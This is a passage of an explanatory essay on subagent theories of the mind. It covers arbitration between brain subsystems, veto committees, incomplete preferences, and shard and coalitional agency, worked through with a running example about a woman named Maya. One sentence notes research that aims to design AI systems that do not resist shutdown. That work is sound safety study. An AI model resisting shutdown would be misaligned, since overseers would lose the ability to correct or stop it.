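where π_c is the plan that looks best in the simplified version, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task, and C(c) is the number of details the person has to consider. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, but only two affect which route is best. If the best route is worth 20 and each obstacle costs 1 to consider, representing all seven gives 20 − 7 = 13. Representing only the two that matter gives 20 − 2 = 18. Ignoring them all might lead to a route worth only 12, with nothing to subtract.

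To test whether people simplify in this way, Ho and colleagues asked 161 participants to move a dot through twelve such mazes and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the formula predicted they should represent. In another experiment, participants also tended to remember obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it, so they were not simply remembering what they had passed. The formula contributed more to predicting their memory than any of ten alternatives, including visual cues and standard methods of searching for a route.

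Finding the best simplification could itself take a lot of computation. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to select from seven obstacles, and more than a billion ways to select from 30 colleagues. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good selection. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2026) offers a partial answer. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment, and found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of those closest to it, whether or not these mattered for the route. People came closer to the ideal selection when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze. Spatial attention seems to provide a quick first selection that includes some irrelevant neighbours.

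If people simplify social situations in a similar way, Maya's brain doesn't need an accurate ranking of all 30 colleagues before a meeting. It might represent only her boss, a rival and the person who decides on promotions. This would usually be enough, but she would be unprepared if a junior colleague turned out to influence her boss. The mazes can't show whether people choose social details this well, because every obstacle was visible and the task didn't involve other people's opinions.

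### Several readouts from one world model

Suppose one subsystem tracks status, another company, a third threats and a fourth potential partners. All four need information about who people are and how they are likely to react. If each had its own 13,050-judgement model of a 30-person group, the four models would contain 52,200 judgements. If they shared one model and each needed only 30 numbers to extract its own signal from it, the total would be 13,050 + 4 × 30 = 13,170. Whatever the exact figures, the more work a model takes to build, the more there is to gain by sharing it.

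Several readouts from one world model therefore need fewer resources than several complete minds. A readout here is a small circuit that turns part of the world model into a single signal, such as how well other people think of Maya. Kulveit's committee already uses this design, with a single planner that models the world and subsystems that score the futures it considers. Dulberg's modular agent falls between the two designs, because its four learners received the same input but each had to learn separately how to interpret it.

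Minds can also benefit from divisions that don't correspond to different needs. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, modular networks handled unfamiliar versions of a navigation task better than undivided networks, even when the undivided ones had trained ten times longer. The modules performed different computations in pursuit of one goal, so the usefulness of modularity doesn't by itself show that each motive has its own module.

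Sharing knowledge is also risky, because when every motive in a brain depends on the same world model, an error in that model can mislead all of them at once. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared simulated agents in a maze whose layout changed. One agent relied on stored values and often failed when a new barrier blocked its usual route. Another planned with a full model and generally found better routes, but after a change it had to explore extensively to correct the model. A third used a successor representation, which stores where each place tends to lead, and learned to avoid the new dead ends after a few trials.

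The resources needed for tracking also probably limit how elaborate Kulveit's subsystems are. He supposes that some of them model their rivals in a basic way. If each of ten subsystems modelled the other nine, the brain would need 90 models, which would take a lot of resources if each rival were almost a complete person. Elsewhere, Kulveit describes bounded subagents that interact only with their local neighbourhood, which would require far fewer models.

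A shared world model is plausible because it needs fewer resources than several separate ones, but that doesn't prove that brains have one. A better test would be how quickly a new fact affects different motives. Suppose Maya learns that her boss has lost his job. If her subsystems share a world model, her fear of him, her desire for his approval and her plans for promotion should all begin to change at once, without a separate lesson for each. If each subsystem has its own model, some of these motives should persist as if he were still her boss. Lingering nervousness around him wouldn't be enough to show that the models are separate, because a readout can keep an old association after the shared model has changed.

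## How do the subsystems settle on one action, and does the whole have a utility function?

Maya is hungry and has spent the day alone. For the evening she can order a feast for one (A), go for a walk with friends who have already eaten (B), or share a small supper with a neighbour (C). One subsystem in her brain tracks food and another tracks company, and each puts a value on every option:

| Option | Food | Company | Sum | Highest single value |
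| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, feast alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, walk with friends | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C, supper with neighbour | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

She can do only one of these things, so her brain needs arbitration, a process that uses the values from several subsystems to choose one action. If it adds the values, she has supper with the neighbour. If it picks the option with the highest single value, she orders the feast. If either subsystem can block a change of plan that lowers its value, she keeps whichever of the three plans she already has, because any switch lowers one of the two values.

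The rules also respond differently when her needs change. Suppose the drive weight for food stays at 1 while the weight for company varies. A brain that adds values chooses the supper as long as the weight for company is between two-thirds and 2. A brain that follows the strongest bid never chooses the supper, which is the compromise, at any weights, because the feast always gets a higher bid from food and the walk always gets a higher bid from company.

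Under the adding rule, the weighted sum is a utility function for Maya, at least while the weights stay the same. The strongest-bid rule also ranks the three options, but when chance is involved it can lead to choices that nobody maximising expected utility could make. Suppose she can toss a coin between the feast and the walk. On average the toss is worth 5 for food and 4.5 for company, so its highest bid is 5, which loses to the supper's 6. Maya would then prefer either the feast or the walk to the supper, but prefer the supper to a coin toss that is certain to give her one of the other two. The unanimity rule doesn't rank the options.

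### Bidding in the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are thought to resolve conflicts between motor commands. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) describes a model by Redgrave and colleagues in which many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against actions. Connections loop back from the basal ganglia to these systems, so a strong bid from one system can inhibit the others. The competition continues until one action is dominant enough to go ahead.

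Sotala's example is a diner in a restaurant at Jurassic Park. While she eats, the hunger system's successful bids inhibit the threat system, which might otherwise make her jump up for no reason. Then two velociraptors charge through the window. The threat system's bid to run away becomes much stronger, and the basal ganglia begin to inhibit the hunger system instead. This widens the gap between the two bids, and she runs.

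The feedback should keep an animal from dithering, but it also makes the outcome depend on what the animal was already doing. Suppose eating has a bid of 8, running away has a bid of 10, and whichever action is under way lowers the other's bid by 3. An animal that is eating will keep eating, since 8 beats 7, while one that is running will keep running, since 10 beats 5. The bid for running away would have to rise above 11 to interrupt the meal.

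This model can work more like adding values or more like following the strongest bid, depending on what the subsystems send. If each subsystem bids for every option in proportion to its value, and the bids for each option are added, the supper wins with 12. If each bids only for its favourite, no subsystem bids for the supper and the feast wins. A compromise can win only if the arbitrator receives information about second choices.

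### Weakness of will as disagreement

Sotala uses the bidding model to explain akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. His example is someone who checks social media whenever he is bored, although he thinks he would have better ideas if he let his mind wander. Checking social media has often led to something interesting, so the bids for it carry a lot of weight. When he notices what he is about to do, a slower, goal-directed system can bid for letting his mind wander instead. If that turns out to be more pleasant, learning gradually increases the weight of its bids until it wins without the slower system's support.

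On this account, he keeps checking his phone because part of his brain isn't yet convinced that stopping is better. The benefits of the phone are immediate and he has experienced them many times, while the benefits of letting his mind wander are uncertain and come later. The phone also sometimes produces a better idea.

Some subsystems can block a change even when most of the others favour it. Sotala calls these protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a set of parts. He describes a man called Eric who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people, so one protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third produces exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse for breaking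 his promises.

Sotala calls a person coherent if she switches to a better strategy for achieving her goals once she becomes aware of it. He thinks people can do this when the mind as a whole is confident enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted protector opposes it, and the person's life has enough slack to try it out. By this standard, even Eric may be more coherent than he seems, since saying no might still look too dangerous to his mind as a whole.

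The account explains failures well after the fact, but it is hard to test, because we can suppose a protector behind any failure. Some of the evidence Sotala cites also has a simpler explanation. Redgrave and colleagues report that rats under chronic stress become insensitive to changes in the value of an outcome, and attribute this to habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response directly. This kind of habit doesn't depend on the outcome's value, so it doesn't conflict with the goal-directed system over which outcome is better. Steep discounting of future rewards could also explain why someone checks his phone, even if he has only one value function.

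Sotala suggests that the strength of a bid reflects both how likely an action is to be best and how important the subsystem's concern is, so that the brain does something like an expected utility calculation. But expected utility also depends on how much better or worse each outcome would be. An action that is probably slightly better but might be disastrous should often lose. Giving extra weight to protectors only roughly corrects for leaving out the size of these differences.

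### Learning while others share control

So far we have assumed that each subsystem knows what the options are worth to it. In practice it has to learn this, and what happens after an action depends partly on the other subsystems.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) designed an agent much like the later modular one of Dulberg and colleagues. Their agent has a separate learner for each reward and an arbitrator that adds up the learners' Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward a learner expects if the agent takes a given action now. Russell and Zimdars argue that adding these estimates works better than having each learner recommend an action. It also lets the arbitrator take into account the learners' second choices, which are lost when each learner recommends only one action.

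However, the result depends on how the learners calculate their Q-values. In Q-learning, a common method, a learner assumes that after the current action it will always get the action it considers best. This assumption is often wrong when learners share control. Suppose Maya can either go to her neighbour's for supper or go into town, where she must choose between the feast and the walk. The food learner values going into town at 10 because it assumes she will choose the feast. The company learner values it at 9 because it assumes she will choose the walk. The total is 19, compared with 12 for the supper, so she goes into town. But she can have only one of the two there, and ends up with a total of 10.

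Another method, called Sarsa, learns from the action the agent actually takes next. In town Maya chooses the feast, since 10 is more than 9. The food learner's estimate for going into town therefore settles at 10 and the company learner's at 0. Their total of 10 is less than the 12 for going to her neighbour's, so she now goes there. Russell and Zimdars show that separate Sarsa learners, unlike separate Q-learners, lead to the best policy for the whole agent.

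If brain subsystems learn in the second way, each one's estimates depend on how much influence the others have. If Maya began to value company more and chose the walk whenever she was in town, the food learner's estimate of 10 would be out of date, even though the food in town hadn't changed. Her subsystems might need many evenings to adjust to a change in only one of them.

### A committee with vetoes

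John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the theory of the unanimity rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his model, each member of a committee has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if it makes no member worse off. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If Maya were indifferent between the feast and the walk, she would accept a free swap in either direction, whereas a committee with vetoes would refuse both swaps.

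The committee's choices therefore depend on history. Suppose Maya starts the evening with no plans, worth (0, 0). If someone offers her the feast first, neither subsystem objects, and she then turns down everything else. If someone offers her the walk first, she sticks with the walk. Someone who saw only her current options could not predict what she would do.

Wentworth deals with this by including the history in the description of the state. In his example, someone prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them. Financial markets have hidden states too, because how wealth is distributed among the traders affects what the market as a whole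 will hold, even when prices are the same.

Inconsistent preferences usually make an agent exploitable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. A committee in which every member has a veto can't be exploited this way, because no trade it accepts leaves any member worse off, and so no series of such trades can either. If at least one member cares about money, the committee will never end up with the same goods and less money.

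A committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The minimum number of members it needs is the order dimension of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher in all of them.

- A complete ranking has order dimension 1, because a single member can represent it.
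- Maya's three options have order dimension 2. So would a thousand options with no preference between any of them, since one member could rank them in some order and the other in reverse.
- Suppose a package can include food, company and rest, in any combination, and someone prefers one package to another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. These eight packages have order dimension 3.

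The order dimension is the size of the smallest committee that would make the same choices, which may be very different from the number of subsystems in the brain. Fifty subsystems with vetoes could easily leave a thousand options unranked, and so could one person who finds them too hard to compare. If the brain instead adds up the subsystems' values, fifty subsystems can produce a complete ranking, so incomplete preferences come from the veto and not just from having several subsystems.

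Wentworth suggested that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers, because human behaviour seems to depend so much on history. His argument covered only choices without uncertainty, and he left uncertain outcomes as an open problem. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* partly addresses this problem. It takes a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and drops the requirement that preferences be complete. The preferences are then represented by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. In general, the value these expected utilities give an outcome can depend on which state of the world occurs. Nau needs a stronger axiom to get a set in which each member has one probability distribution and one utility function that doesn't depend on the state.

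Researchers can also test whether people's preferences are complete. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, which allows some pairs of options to be incomparable. They show that even aggregate choice data can sometimes rule out the possibility that everyone has complete preferences, and apply their methods to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. But a voter might be unable to compare two candidates because she knows too little about them, so a test like this can't show that she has conflicting subsystems.

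### A contract that completes the preferences

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with vetoes misses out on gains, and that its members have a reason to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have different tastes:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
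| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and either of them can veto the swap. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would both gain by allowing the two swaps.

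No utility function fits this pattern. The pair won't trade between mushroom and anchovy in either direction, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If we took this to mean that all three have the same utility, we would contradict the fact that both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which each gives up a veto. Whether both benefit depends on how often each kind of offer comes up. Suppose they expect 20 offers of anchovy when they have mushroom, and 60 offers of pepperoni when they have anchovy, all on separate evenings. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would lose more than he gained. So they randomise. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one-third, which they settle by a single draw when they sign. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become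 pepperoni:

| Expected change | David | John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 mushroom to anchovy | +40 | −20 |
| 20 anchovy to pepperoni | −20 | +40 |
| Total | +20 | +20 |

The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and the overall effect is to turn 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. In that case, some contract improves the expected outcome by the members' own standards. If no such trio of options exists, a utility function can describe the committee, because the function can give the same number to options that the committee doesn't rank. A stable committee therefore acts like a single utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down.

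Maya can't rank any of her three options against another, so they don't contain such a trio. But suppose her current plan is a worse supper at her neighbour's, worth (5, 5) because the oven is broken. She prefers the proper supper, worth (6, 6), but can't rank the feast against either supper. If she could reach the proper supper only by first switching to the feast, the company subsystem would block the switch to the feast and the food subsystem would block the switch away from it. She would keep the worse supper, although both subsystems would gain from the proper one.

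### Could brain subsystems make such a contract?

John and David need similar beliefs about which offers will come. If David expected far more offers of pepperoni than John did, there might be no probabilities that both found attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance could sometimes make up for the difference. Similar beliefs may be easier to achieve for subsystems in a brain than for two people, at least if the subsystems all get their signals from one world model. Then a new fact about the neighbour's oven would reach both of Maya's subsystems at once.

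It is harder to see what would make the contract binding. Once Maya has the feast, the food subsystem has already received its share of the deal, and it loses 4 if she moves on to the supper. Courts and reputations hold people to their promises, but subsystems have no obvious equivalent. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Marvin Minsky describes once keeping himself awake to work by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem, which made him angry. Minsky thought that self-control has to work in such roundabout ways because an animal that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die. If he is right, evolution has removed the direct connections that one subsystem would need to enforce a deal with another.

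The members also need foresight to see why they should sign the contract. In the pizza example, John and David plan ahead when they write the contract but look only at the current offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, but say it makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, shapes the preferences in advance. For a brain, such shaping seems more plausible than a contract between subsystems, because a hunger loop can't bargain but learning can adjust how much weight its signal gets. An arbitrator that adds values from Sarsa learners would move Maya from the worse supper to the feast and then to the better supper without any contract, because it would compare totals of 10 and 12.

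Readers discussing *Why Not Subagents?* objected that contracts can take a lot of resources, and that rational agents with private information can't always make every beneficial trade (the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem). Simple subsystems might avoid part of this problem, because a signal that depends directly on blood chemistry is hard to exaggerate. A subsystem sophisticated enough to negotiate, though, might also be able to overstate its needs.

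Another reader pointed out that some choices are irreversible. Suppose only one of two people can survive. Neither will agree to a deal that involves his own death, even if it would improve the average outcome, because no later trade can bring him back. Wentworth replied that a weaker version of the argument still holds, in which the committee is indifferent to adding a preference about a trade that has no chance of occurring. But indifference gives the committee no reason to complete its preferences. Many of the choices people feel most divided about, such as whether to have a child, are hard or impossible to undo.

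### Can incomplete preferences survive?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagreed that a committee needs complete preferences to avoid missing out. The question matters to his own work, because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. He argued that committees miss out because they veto trades one at a time. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available one ends at least as well by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

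With this rule, Maya would not stay with the broken oven if she knew that the feast could lead to the proper supper. She could move to the feast and then either stay there or go on to the supper, since she can't rank those two. She avoids the bad outcome even though her preferences remain incomplete.

Thornley argued that an agent that can foresee the available trades can follow the Caprice Rule, so it has no need to complete its preferences. An agent that can't foresee them won't notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He accepted that a designer with foresight could complete the preferences of an agent without it, but thought this was a different and weaker conclusion.

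He also gave a case where completing the preferences doesn't help. Suppose an agent can't rank A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing an improved version of A that was available by way of B. The other half, choosing B means missing an improved version of B that was available by way of A. An agent that can't see ahead and chooses A with probability p will miss an improvement with probability

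0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A fixed preference for A or for B would make no difference. A designer can reduce the risk only by knowing that one kind of situation is more common.

Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't tell whether pepperoni will come later. Thornley replied that an agent can treat anchovy as a lottery over what it may lead to, and apply the rule to lotteries. Wentworth also noted that the agent in Thornley's examples is indifferent to completing its preferences rather than opposed to it. Thornley acknowledged that this indifference remains an issue. An agent with no reason to complete its preferences might still end up doing so.

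Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general result with a similar rule. An agent that follows the rule avoids any plan still available that is worse than another acceptable plan. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

An agent following the rule might still gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice limits the next. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows which situations might arise. If it discovers options it had never considered, it may sometimes have to favour one of two options that it can't compare. But if the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to those in its own group and to none outside it, the agent can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are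 groups.

Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay to water, because tomorrow it may go to the water.

Wentworth objected that behavior is what matters, and that once an agent has selected a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences. On his reading, Petersen's rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the beginning. Petersen replied that the agent could choose differently if it faced the same options again, which an agent with a fixed strict preference would not do. They disagree partly about whether a preference is a fact about one course of action or about everything an agent would be willing to do.

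Petersen also stressed that the results don't rely on subagents, because a single agent can have incomplete preferences too. So even if people have stable incomplete preferences, this won't by itself show that they consist of several agents. And if the brain adds up bids, the debate about vetoes may have little to do with how people choose.

### When a divided mind acts like one agent

Kulveit gave a different reason for doubting that the whole mind has a utility function. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, he compared the mind's decisions to the outcomes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

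Suppose Maya has one subsystem for work and another for rest, and on each evening both can either press for everything or give some ground. The first number in each cell is the payoff for work and the second is the payoff for rest:

| | Rest gives ground | Rest presses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work gives ground | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Work presses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both subsystems compromise, she works for two hours and then sleeps well. If neither does, she sits at her desk half asleep and gets little work done and little sleep. The second outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither subsystem can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If only one compromised, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.

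When the game repeats, each subsystem's behaviour can depend on what happened before. Maya might have a balanced month, then a week of miserable evenings at her desk, and then a few days when she does nothing but rest. Kulveit argues that such a series of outcomes, treated as the choices of one agent, doesn't in general maximise any utility function. This can't apply to utility functions over whole histories, because one of those could fit any series by giving the highest value to whatever happened. But a function that assigns a fixed value to each kind of evening can't explain why she keeps switching, unless she is indifferent between them.

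Kulveit thinks people come closer to maximising a utility function in two situations. In the first, a single subsystem is mainly in control and the decision doesn't involve very complex modelling of the world. He therefore expects more consistent choices in experiments on narrow subjects than in decisions that involve very different needs. In the second, the subsystems manage to bargain, trade, or otherwise combine their interests, though he warns that the result may hold only for a time. For example, if Maya's brain adds values, she will choose the supper on most evenings, but the feast when her need for company falls below two-thirds of her need for food. He expects the least consistent behaviour when subsystems settle into an equilibrium like the evenings at the desk. Conflict between them can also lead to inaction.

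Sotala and Kulveit would look for different signs of a mind that works well. A person with one dominant subsystem might make perfectly consistent choices while most of her needs go unmet. Kulveit raises the possibility that if some process selected a mind made of subagents for consistent behaviour, one subsystem might take control and eliminate its opposition. If Maya's food subsystem did this, she would order the feast every evening, and her choices would fit a utility function just as well as if she always had supper with her neighbour.

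## Are the subsystems agents?

In Maya's choice between the feast, the walk and the supper, each subsystem was only a column of numbers. Kulveit hypothesizes that at least some subsystems also pursue goals of their own and model their rivals. If he is right, more can go wrong in a mind. A signal can be too strong or too weak, but an agent could also exaggerate its needs, wait until its rivals are weak, or back out of a deal.

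### Degrees of agency

Agency comes in degrees, and at least four abilities contribute to it:

1. A system has a goal if it keeps bringing some variable back towards a particular state after disturbances.
2. It chooses among means if it takes another route when something blocks the usual one.
3. It plans if it compares the likely results of several actions before taking any of them.
4. It counters a rival if it predicts what another subsystem will do and changes its own behaviour to get a better result.

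| | Goal | Choice of means | Planning | Countering rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hunger circuit | Yes | Very little | Forecasts a meal's effect but compares no plans | No evidence |
| Therapist's "part" | Yes | Yes, as therapists describe it | Yes, as therapists describe it | Yes, as therapists describe it |

A habit ranks below a thermostat because a cue triggers it whether or not the result is still worth having. The bottom row depends on taking the therapists' descriptions literally. In Sotala's example of Eric, the protector that keeps him away from people seems to foresee that another protector will make him agree to whatever people ask. But Eric would behave the same way if he had learned two separate lessons, that refusing is dangerous and that meeting people leads to work.

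Kulveit describes his subsystems as optimising a utility function, but even very simple systems fit that description. A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as if it were minimising the difference between the room's temperature and 20. He also claims that some subsystems model their rivals, which is a harder condition to meet.

*Notes on Compositional Agency* reports a strict criterion that the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in conversation. A part counts as a subagent only if it advances its purposes by responding strategically to its situation in the wider world. The notes contrast this with the biologist Michael Levin's view that there is no sharp line between agents and other things. If we could score agency, a system with a given score would consist of parts that score slightly lower. A hunger circuit would have a little agency by Levin's standard and none by Ngo's.

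It is also unclear whose abilities we should count. A hungry mouse that finds its usual path blocked will take another, so the mouse chooses among means. In Kulveit's committee, a single planner makes this choice for every subsystem. If we count the planner as part of the hunger subsystem, we should equally count it as part of the thirst subsystem. The two "agents" would then share more than 99% of their contents, by the earlier illustrative figures for a shared world model and its readouts. It seems more accurate to describe them as one planner with two inputs.

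In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a system will do from physical laws, from what it is designed to do, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Kulveit calls a system an agent if the third method is useful. An engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring can't predict it any better by attributing a desire to it. A hunger subsystem would pass the test only if it did things that are easier to predict from its supposed beliefs and desires than from its set point and inputs.

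### Why a subsystem might learn to compete

In 2025, Ngo gave the best argument for expecting real rivals among the subsystems. The main obstacle to achieving one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience should develop ways to avoid or win conflicts. In the discussion of *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit had similarly suggested that game-like interactions could develop naturally in a sufficiently complex predictive system.

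Whether a subsystem learns to exaggerate depends on what it learns from. Suppose Maya's brain adds the values from two learners, and the food learner begins to output 20 for the feast, which is really worth 10. The feast's total rises to 20 and beats the supper's 12. If learning corrects the food learner's forecasts, the exaggeration will not last, because the feast brings 10 instead of the predicted 20 and the error of −10 lowers the estimate. But if learning strengthens whatever output led to more food, it will strengthen the exaggeration, because the feast brings 10 in food value and the supper only 6.

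Reward prediction errors correct forecasts. The evidence for separate teaching signals in mice therefore supports a kind of learner that would soon stop exaggerating, because the errors would correct its forecasts. It might keep exaggerating if another process also trained its output based on the results.

Evolution may also limit the conflict. A reader discussing Ngo's theory suggested that things cooperate to about the extent that selection acts on them as a group. Ants in a colony mostly cooperate because the colony succeeds or fails as a whole. The subsystems in a brain share a body and a set of genes, so by the same reasoning they should mostly cooperate too. But learning during life can strengthen one circuit at the expense of another, so strategic conflict is more plausible between learned motives than between hunger and thirst.

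### One system with several sets of beliefs

Sotala allows a weaker reading, in which parts are passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. Suppose that after a good day at work, Maya thinks a promotion would be wonderful. After an evening with her sister, who never sees her own children, she thinks the promotion would ruin her life. The same planning system may produce both judgments, using whichever memories come to mind most easily at the time.

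This explains how people can sincerely contradict themselves, and why a decision made last week can feel like someone else's. It is also simpler than an explanation with several agents, because it doesn't require Maya to have one planner that favours the promotion and another that opposes it.

The reading fits bodily needs less well, since a mouse can be hungry and thirsty at once and has separate neurons that signal each need. But for an adult's conflicts about work and family, a single system with changing access to its beliefs is a serious alternative to Kulveit's subagents. The two accounts also make different predictions, because a subsystem that runs in parallel with the others could work out a strategy in the background, which a set of beliefs can't do while the system isn't using them.

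### How reinforcement could form a value

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, in which learning creates the subsystems behind particular values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and that certain contexts activate. One of their examples is a baby who likes juice:

1. Juice reaches the baby's tongue, and an inborn circuit produces a reward.
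2. The reward strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, such as those that led from seeing the pouch to grabbing it.
3. When the baby next sees a pouch, those computations are more likely to run again.
4. Later rewards strengthen earlier steps too, such as moving around to find the pouch or working out where it might be.

Credit assignment is the process by which a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, applies it to friendship. A friend's smile produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts generalise and over time form a friendship shard that influences choices in similar situations.

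A hunger circuit exists before the first meal, has a set point, and becomes more active as the deficit grows, wherever the animal is, whereas a shard forms only through reinforcement, needs no set point, and becomes active in situations that resemble the ones where it formed. The sight of a pouch might activate the baby's juice shard even if she has just drunk enough. If she is thirsty in a strange room with nothing to remind her of juice, the shard might stay inactive while her thirst neurons fire. The two mechanisms can also work together, because relieving thirst can be the reward that forms a shard.

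Shards can vary in how much agency they have. At first, the juice shard is hardly more than a habit of grabbing. Once the baby has a world model, the shard can favour any plan that the model predicts will lead to juice, including plans she has never tried. The shard then has a goal and some choice of means, though it may still depend on a shared planner to produce the options. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same approach to AI systems that learn by reinforcement, and looks for systematic relationships between the rewards an agent received and the values it learned.

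One reader compared shards to the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of a lamprey's brain control different behaviours, such as attaching to a rock or fleeing a predator. Each region gathers information about the surroundings and the body, which determines how strongly it bids for control. This shows that context can activate competing influences in quite a simple brain. But each region responds to conditions such as a nearby predator, without predicting how the other regions will bid. Some of these behaviours may be inborn, so the lamprey is weak evidence that learning creates such regions.

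The same reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons can move between shards, and thought the theory needed a mathematical definition. A later reviewer considered most of its claims true or nearly true, but found almost none of the true ones original, because they had already appeared in research on active inference and in earlier multi-agent theories. The new claims seemed confused to the reviewer, including the claim that genes can't access human values.

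### Coalitions at every scale

Ngo wants a theory that describes subagents, people, companies and countries in the same terms. He calls his approach coalitional agency, because it treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, which are themselves coalitions. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. If we require a lot of consistency, a subagent might be a person's beliefs and desires about a single object, but if we require less, it can be a whole ideology. So Maya's brain has no single correct number of subagents, and this definition can't by itself establish that any of them plan.

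The theory is meant to avoid a problem with adding up utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, with utility proportional to the amount. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has more weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care how they divide the cake. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. Letting one cut the cake and the other choose works better, because each does best by following the procedure.

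Ngo suggests that subagents could combine their predictions through a market and compete to carry out plans through an auction. If the food learner had to pay its bid to carry out a plan and then received the reward, it would lose 10 by bidding 20 for a feast worth 10. This would remove its incentive to exaggerate the feast's value.

For disagreements about values, Ngo suggests a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If food and company each have half the votes and vote for their favourites, the result is the coin toss between the feast and the walk, and both do worse on average than if they had voted for supper with the neighbour. So the rule encourages compromise, although he notes that it also rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands to win bigger concessions.

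This describes how rational subagents could cooperate, but not how brains work. Nobody has found an auction in the basal ganglia in which a losing circuit can save its bid for later decisions. Ngo presented the ideas as half-formed. A critic suggested that subagents might choose a leader at random, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary single agent. Ngo replied that the subagents could get a much better deal than this, and that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by countries that don't.

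### Kulveit's case for a mathematics of nested agents

Kulveit also wants a theory that applies at every level, and sets three requirements for it. The whole and its parts must be the same type of mathematical object. The theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. It must also represent something like goals and beliefs. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames come closer, but Kulveit finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals.

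Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict was scattered across books on war, gambling and board games. Few people then would have expected mathematics to help with cooperation or betrayal. He hopes a similar breakthrough will let us say precisely what it means for a person to be kind to their own parts. He thinks some people run something like an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to get his own desires to trust the whole.

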